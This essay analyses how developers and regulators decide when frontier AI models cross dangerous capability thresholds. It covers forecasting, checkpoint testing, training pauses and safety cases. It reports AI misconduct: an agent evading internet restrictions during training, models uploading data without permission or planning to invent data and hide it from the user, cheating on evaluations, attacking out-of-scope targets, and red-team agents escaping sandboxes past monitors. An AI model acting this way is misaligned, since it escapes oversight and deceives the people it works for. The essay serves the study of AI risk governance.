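Since then, researchers have tried to predict particular abilities directly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two approaches. Chen and colleagues use small models to learn how loss depends on compute, then predict performance on a task from the loss. Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. They fit a curve to this shift to estimate how large a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

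Snell and colleagues' method works only up to about four times the scale of the models they have tested. A developer could use a model at 2.5×10^24 FLOP to make predictions about one at 10^25, but covering a hundredfold increase would take more than three such steps, with a new model at each. Training data quality also affects when abilities appear. According to the survey, the second version of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, showed abilities at an earlier point than the first because it had better data. A developer that improves its data but relies on an old curve should therefore expect a threshold crossing to come earlier than forecast.

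Chance also makes the timing of a crossing harder to predict. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values on simple tasks, such as reproducing a token from earlier in a sequence. Pythia models are small language models with many public checkpoints. At the smallest sizes, some models never learned to reproduce the token. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did, but at different points in training, with the larger models learning earlier on average. Even a forecaster who knew a model's size, data and design would therefore have had to give a range of dates. These models are tiny and the task is easy, and it is unclear how much of the randomness remains in a model thousands of times larger.

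*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from looking inside models in five Pythia suites as they learned to copy repeated sequences. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models had almost no copying ability, but an internal component that copying depends on was already about ten times as strong as its baseline. By the next measurement, the ability had almost fully developed. An alarm based on this component went off earlier than the best possible alarm based on loss in four of the five suites, and it never went off after copying had emerged.

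The prediction the researchers registered in advance failed, though, because the component gave more warning than they expected and loss also did better than expected. All five suites jumped at about the same point, 2.1 billion tokens, and each configuration was run only once, so it is unclear from the data whether the method would have forecast the timing of an individual run. The researchers knew which component to watch because earlier work had explained how models copy, but nobody has a comparable explanation for how a model becomes useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

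### Compute as a substitute

If specific abilities are this hard to forecast, a regulator might use compute instead and accept the errors. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds the same year, saying that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

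A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5 provided a case relevant to both positions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

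Anyone outside OpenAI who had extended that pattern would have been badly wrong about compute, which is supposed to be easy to predict. A developer that has reserved the chips can predict its own compute, but a regulator planning its staff, or a forecaster estimating when some company will cross a threshold, has to guess what developers will decide. This is partly why the early notice in EU law is valuable.

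The case also shows that compute is a poor way to rank models, since it puts GPT-4.5 above its successor. It is weaker evidence against using compute as a filter, which only has to catch the models that deserve scrutiny. A threshold set well below both models would have caught both. The filter would fail if a dangerous model fell below the threshold, and developers who get more ability out of a smaller pre-training run are moving in that direction. Effective compute would correct for some of this, but someone would have to estimate the correction, and the developer could no longer get the answer by multiplying four numbers. Hooker's objection therefore seems strongest against a fixed threshold that nobody updates, and Heim and Koessler's defence holds as long as a model below the threshold can still be reviewed for other reasons.

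### How recent forecasts did

Another way to forecast is to extend a trend in test results without considering its causes. AISI has done this for hacking. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

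In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

Such a revision can move a forecast by more than a year. Suppose a government wanted extra safeguards once a model could reliably do eight-hour hacking tasks. Starting from sixteen minutes at Sonnet 4.5's release, it takes about 4.9 doublings to reach eight hours. At eight months per doubling, that takes 39 months, which gives a date around the start of 2029. At 4.7 months, it takes 23 months, which gives a date in the summer of 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time.

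Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them. But its setup probably understated the models' abilities, because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold. Leaving out any single model moved AISI's February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but a trend that fits every past model well can still miss the next one. AISI never offered the curve as a prediction, and it says the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. A government that had used the curve to set a planning date would have been more than a year late on the faster estimate.

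Experts have made the same kind of mistake when forecasting without a curve. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier questions. Its September 2025 paper found that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports low median forecasts in a newer survey, but the panel disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected the best AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030.

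### Assessments that cover a coming period

For safety, the fastest plausible path matters more than the most likely one. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, has tried to estimate the fastest path for OpenAI's models. Its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 also considered near-future models. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called this "a big step forward" but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved.

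METR concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was very unlikely to produce a model that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human control. But METR had defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, so it had assumed part of its conclusion. It later acknowledged this circularity and said that such assessments should cover a period of time or an increase in compute.

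METR did this in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the following six months of development at OpenAI. The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks, measured at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI uses 80%. METR then resampled its data many times to simulate growth paths, each with a plausible starting point for the model and growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. Its worst case for each future date was the value that only 2.5% of the paths exceeded, which came to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered 20 hours a safe upper limit for most ways of doing the calculation, and judged that even a model at that level would probably not have either of the two abilities.

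The conclusion rested on several assumptions. METR assumed there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs or especially large increases in compute, because it had no way to estimate them. It relied on OpenAI's statements, which it did not verify, that the company had not trained the model to hide its abilities and had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically. It also assumed that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests, as earlier agents had.

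OpenAI's next models stayed within the limit, as far as anyone measured them. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours, with a range of 3.1 to 12.8 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party copy of METR's data. The comparison is not exact, because METR had since expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR 2026). Of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 would have tested the forecast hardest, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had no figure for it when last updated in May 2026.

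Anthropic's models advanced faster than METR had projected for OpenAI's. Metavert gives time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 17.4 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in April, although METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. These figures don't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI, but a regulator that had used its worst case for the whole industry would have been wrong within five months.

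Time horizons then became hard to interpret. In June 2026, a month after the six-month period ended, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice changed the estimate by about an hour.

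METR called none of the three figures robust. It still did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, so by its own later judgement the November conclusion about danger had held. But it based that judgement partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend, which it had earlier extended using measurements and was now using to interpret one.

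Anthropic used a simpler method for Opus 4.6, a survey in which sixteen employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had already reached their ceiling, so it relied mainly on the survey to conclude that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research.

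METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the employee survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then changed to the lowest answer, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

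METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic made its determination before those months of use. For earlier warning, METR suggested tracking measures that change before test scores do, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes working with developers to analyse how much their AI systems are speeding up progress inside the company. Such a speed-up is one way the trend behind all these forecasts could break.

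## What can be determined while a model is still being trained?

Once a training run has begun, the developer can test saved checkpoints instead of relying on forecasts alone. OpenAI runs evaluations throughout training and uses the results to plan safeguards, according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, describes such testing as typical.

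### Testing a checkpoint

Testers copy the saved weights to separate machines so the run can continue while they work. A checkpoint from pre-training needs extra preparation because it only continues text. If a tester asks it to find the flaw in a program, it may write more questions of the same kind instead of answering. Testers put solved examples ahead of the question, or briefly fine-tune a copy to follow instructions and use tools. Then they connect the copy to a scaffold, run each task several times, and compare the score with the threshold and with earlier checkpoints.

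A low score on such a test can greatly understate what the finished model will be able to do. Suppose a checkpoint can identify the twenty commands an attack requires but garbles one command in ten on average, and any garbled command ends the attempt. It would finish the attack about 12% of the time. If ordinary training in tool use cut the error rate to one in a hundred, it would finish about 82% of the time, with no new hacking knowledge. Post-training can also add new abilities, so the gap between a checkpoint and the finished model may be even larger.

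Checkpoints can also look more dangerous than the finished product, because developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused tasks in a hacking test at Astra's rate and solved 80% of the rest would score about 7%, while an earlier checkpoint with the same knowledge and no refusals would score 80%. The 80% score overstates what an ordinary customer will get from the product, but it is the better estimate of the model's latent ability and of what someone who stole the model would get.

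OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 models (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) reports that outside testers received snapshots that differed in both how much training the model had had and how complete its safeguards were. If the score falls from one snapshot to the next, a tester has to find out whether the model has lost an ability or has only started to refuse.

A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected contamination. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which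 it could hardly have memorised.

A model's behaviour can also change between versions. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to succeed Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model so far, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched its developers' intentions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the new version was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. It still hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which suggests that it attributes the problem to the later training rather than the base. A good result on one checkpoint therefore gives limited assurance about the next, even if the two share most of their training.

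### Why some thresholds matter before training ends

A developer needs to test a model before training ends because someone could steal a checkpoint, whereas customers only get the finished model. A thief who copies the weights near the end of pre-training gets most of what the developer paid for, before the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can do the remaining fine-tuning for a small fraction of the original cost.

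A model can also cause harm during training. In much of current reinforcement learning, the model acts as an agent, running code and using search tools on real computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) summarises six reports of smaller cases from training or evaluation, which the company published on 16 September. In one case, a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said the reports did not show how often such cases occurred.

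OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) confirms that the "Critical" threshold requires adequate safeguards during development. In its 1 September post on Astra, OpenAI explained that it has to guard against malicious users and against the model taking harmful actions on its own, and that the danger from the model's own actions is also present during development. A developer that tested for "Critical" only when the model was finished would discover the duty after the period it covers, so testing checkpoints is necessary for this threshold.

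OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, has a narrower scope. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it has deployed internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. A model that is still in training and has not been deployed appears to fall outside this process, although the European Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk from the start of pre-training.

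### The August pause

OpenAI paused some of its training in August without finding that any model had crossed a threshold. It cited the Hugging Face attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Immediately after the attack, it barred frontier models in its research clusters from any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution and then reviewed the other jobs one at a time. During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, engineers strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring.

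OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, researchers did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This was a sensible use of small runs, because part of the question was whether the monitoring and isolation worked, and engineers can check that without a full-size model. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

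Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason in an interview that thezvi quotes. He said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", so the company was worried about its models' behavior as well as their capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of the model's hacking ability.

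OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra had reached "Critical". This is consistent with its framework, which calls for adequate safeguards during development and does not forbid development once they exist. But OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were adequate, and a training run soon gave reason to doubt that they were.

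### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

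The monitoring produced an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. If this alert was highest-priority, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

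OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further by attacking them. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company did not use a capability score to make this decision, because it did not need to know how capable the model was to see that an event had contradicted an assumption it had relied on.

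OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

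"Trivially" does not rule out harder routes. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

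After finding one leak, OpenAI looked for others and found several. This is the best argument for the September pause, since there is little reason to think engineers would have found the same flaws as quickly while training continued. It also casts some doubt on the August restart, which OpenAI approved with at least some of these weaknesses still in place.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it too had interrupted training, pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. According to InfoCom, by the end of November it had also delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incidents. It is unclear from that description whether a test result, a forecast or a general wish to slow down prompted the delay. Anthropic had promised to pause training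 if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios noted in August.

### Safety cases for training

On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied it to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as to deployment.

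Under a capability threshold, the developer continues unless its tests indicate that the model has crossed, whereas with a safety case it must stop unless it can explain why continuing is safe. Poor elicitation does less harm with a safety case, because a low test score is not enough by itself to justify continuing.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* describes what OpenAI would want in place. It concerns only reinforcement learning, and the argument for continuing a run would have roughly these parts:

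- The training does not teach the model to misbehave. Developers clean up the training tasks with AI agents and manual checks, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the work must stop.
- A model that misbehaves anyway cannot get out. Developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service that the model could touch, using checkpoints from frontier runs as the attackers, after analysing whether that is safe.
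- If the model does get out, someone notices in time. Live monitoring catches nearly all harmful actions, even at the price of false alarms. It alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically, and records go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

OpenAI would also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to conceal its intentions, and the monitors rely on its reasoning to detect them.

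The 20 September incident would have contradicted this argument on two points, since the agent got out and the automatic stop failed. The proposal addresses both, but it does not say how strong the evidence has to be, so a developer could follow all of these practices and still not know whether it had shown enough to continue. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can test a wing until it breaks and then build the same wing again, but a model keeps changing during training, so a sandbox that held against one checkpoint has to be tested against the next.

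thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented it. By 18 November it had implemented some of it. OpenAI said then that it had introduced safety cases and that frontier training should have no live internet access. During training it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that a model is aligned. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

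All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to bring in outside reviewers. Their assessments are meant to complement the safety cases, and they can receive checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring records as each one requires. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect a model that planned to do so.

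thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access that employees have. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which limits how much the company can hide.

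None of this shows whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A safety case for training can succeed even for a very dangerous model if the sandbox is very good. Such a case reduces the need for an exact determination during training, but the developer still needs a rough idea of the model's abilities to know how good the sandbox has to be.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November combines the two approaches. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Every developer already tracks loss throughout pre-training, so a developer could work out its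 position at any checkpoint with almost no extra work. Outsiders could not do this, because OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code and nobody else can verify them. Perplexity is also an average over all text, so it is no better than loss at revealing a particular dangerous ability.

### What early determination costs

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run, OpenAI's largest to date, used more than 100,000 chips. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about 34 million chip-hours, worth some $67 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The August pause probably cost far less in idle chips because OpenAI paused only some of its training and moved a lot of compute to monitoring and alignment research. Delay may cost a developer more than idle chips do. For comparison, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused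 AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Permanent monitoring does not clearly take less compute than occasionally pausing training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% overhead, so monitoring ten weeks of inference takes as much compute as two weeks of that inference. But training continues during monitoring, and the developer learns of a problem within hours instead of at the next scheduled test.

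Repeated testing takes more human time than computer time. Testers have to fine-tune each checkpoint and elicit its capabilities again, and in 2024 outside experts had about six weeks, from early August to mid-September, with the first o1 snapshots. A developer could not repeat that every two weeks, so frequent tests have to be automated, with expert study reserved for checkpoints that score unusually well or precede a large new training run.

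The number of false alarms grows with the amount of training. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day and the monitoring wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would get ten false alarms a day, and under OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts, they would have half an hour to clear each one or pause the activity. That seems tolerable if a pause affects a single job, but much less so if it stops a run on 100,000 chips. The more narrowly a developer can pause activity, the more false alarms it can tolerate and the earlier it can act on weak evidence.

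Despite these costs, OpenAI gained time with Astra because its first warning about "Critical" came 25 days before it confirmed the level. It used those weeks to harden its research environments and strengthen the product's protections. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have had to do this work with the model finished and customers waiting, or release Astra late.

The drawback OpenAI itself emphasises is that a developer that pauses can fall behind competitors that do not. In its November proposal, OpenAI cited the September pause as a reason for common standards. It had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

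## What does a determination made just before release establish?

Most of the laws and company policies that call for a determination set their main deadline at release. By then the developer has finished nearly all the training, so testers can examine something close to the product, with its safeguards switched on or off. Outside experts can take part without further training soon making their results obsolete. The developer can still hold the model back, and if it plans to publish the weights, this is its last chance to act on a test result.

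Release also happens on a date that a court can check, unlike the moment when a model became dangerous.

A duty that starts at release comes too late to address dangers during training, and by then the developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks. Even for risks to the public, the determination covers only what testers found in a nearly final model with the methods and time they had.

### Release duties in Europe and the United States

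Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment before they place a systemic-risk model on the market. Samwald and colleagues divide the assessment into four steps, in which the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which takes more than test scores. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies, so results from a late checkpoint can count if the model has changed little since.

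When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that failed to show everything the model can do, and people who bypass the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues do not fix the margin's size, but they suggest considering how accurate similar past assessments were. Suppose a company's threshold on a hacking test is 60, and its last three models each gained about eight points in the months after release as users built better scaffolds. A new model that scores 55 is below the threshold, but with an eight-point margin the company should treat it as having crossed the threshold.

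The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what margins it used, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to see whether a model failed a hacking task because the task was too hard or because the model refused to try. The company must attach any available reports from independent evaluators, or justify having used none.

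The AI Office gets no fixed period before release to read any of this. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The developer therefore makes the determination, and the regulator checks it afterwards.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires less. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and the compute for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers, rather than the law, define the capability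 thresholds in a published framework, which they must then follow. A developer that finds a model over its own threshold can still release it if the framework allows this and the developer does not mislead the public about the risk.

A model that stays inside the company does not trigger SB 53's transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But a large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its assessments before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

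A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. So two companies could add the same amount of reinforcement learning to a released model, and only one might have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the releases below.

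### Astra from August to September

A model reaches the "Critical" level that OpenAI considered for Astra if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels, without human intervention, in many real-world critical systems that are hardened, meaning that engineers have closed off the easy ways in. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

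When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical", it had a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts. It published no scores, and nobody outside the company could check the evidence. Testing by government agencies and outside safety organisations was still to come. The evidence was enough to justify precautions, because OpenAI was claiming only that it could not show Astra to be below the threshold.

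By 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its experts had run longer trials on real software. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, standard tools, web access and a goal, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help.

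Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the operating system and use one of them to gain higher privileges.

On 1 September the public had only a short description of these trials and the reports from a press briefing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) said this was the first time any model had posed a "critical" risk under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI disclosed the running times, the weaker browser build and the outside testers' results in the system card on 3 September, as the rollout began. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at "High".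 Irregular, a security company, ran the last two tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
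| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular also reported that no attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. These results fit poorly with the "Critical" rating, because OpenAI's definition requires success against hardened systems, and its first version requires success against many of them. The system card describes only two such targets in detail.

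The two sets of results may be compatible. Irregular may have a stricter idea of "fully hardened" than OpenAI, and OpenAI's experts misjudged their first browser build. But a strict reader of the first definition could still conclude that OpenAI had proved the ability on a couple of systems and inferred the rest. The inference was reasonable, because a working attack on the official release of a browser is hard to explain away and waiting for Astra to break ten more systems would have been a large risk. The rating is a judgement about when the evidence was strong enough, and another company with the same results might have stopped at "cannot rule out".

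The same system card's finding about biology is less certain. OpenAI rated Astra "High" as a precaution because it passed the chosen score on three of four tests. One of the three has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge biologists pick up in the laboratory, and its chosen score was 80%. Astra scored 63%, but OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raised the score to 90%. The pass therefore depended on about 16 questions that Astra had refused or evaded.

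For the "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI also tested a version that it had not trained to refuse. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests, but OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and for three of them it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The finding that Astra is not "Critical" in biology is therefore easier to dispute than the finding that it is "High". OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the "High" tests, because recent models score so well that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

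OpenAI also had to decide before release whether its safeguards were good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership based that decision on an internal report, which the public system card summarises. The safeguards make a large difference to what customers get. With ordinary access, Astra fully completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack for a known type of flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The capability rating applies to the model in both cases, so a hospital's security team could learn very little from it about the risk from an ordinary account. To judge that risk, the team would need to know how often people get past the safeguards. Four outside companies tried to get past them before release and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass, but OpenAI's own automated searches found several that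 it then had to fix.

AISI tested Astra's behaviour in a simulated hacking exercise with a hard problem and internet access that seemed to be open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Other AI models simulated all the systems, so nobody was harmed. These figures are in the system card, so OpenAI apparently had them when it released the model.

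AISI published more results on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that Astra completed simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher rate presumably reflects a different set-up.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters more, because the two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's test. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Both tests measure whether a model that is stuck will go outside its task. AISI noted that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only because it had recognised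 a simulation, the result is weaker evidence about real use. But a model might also behave well in OpenAI's test because it recognised a simulation.

Someone deciding on 3 September whether Astra was safer than its predecessor would have found OpenAI's comparison in the system card but none from AISI. OpenAI also changed the system card after release, adding a caution on 9 September that seeing no failures in its tests does not show that the model will be reliable in other settings.

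### Two other outcomes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without determining whether it had crossed the threshold of being able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for its earlier models but not for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required, including better protection for the model's weights and filters aimed at questions about these weapons.

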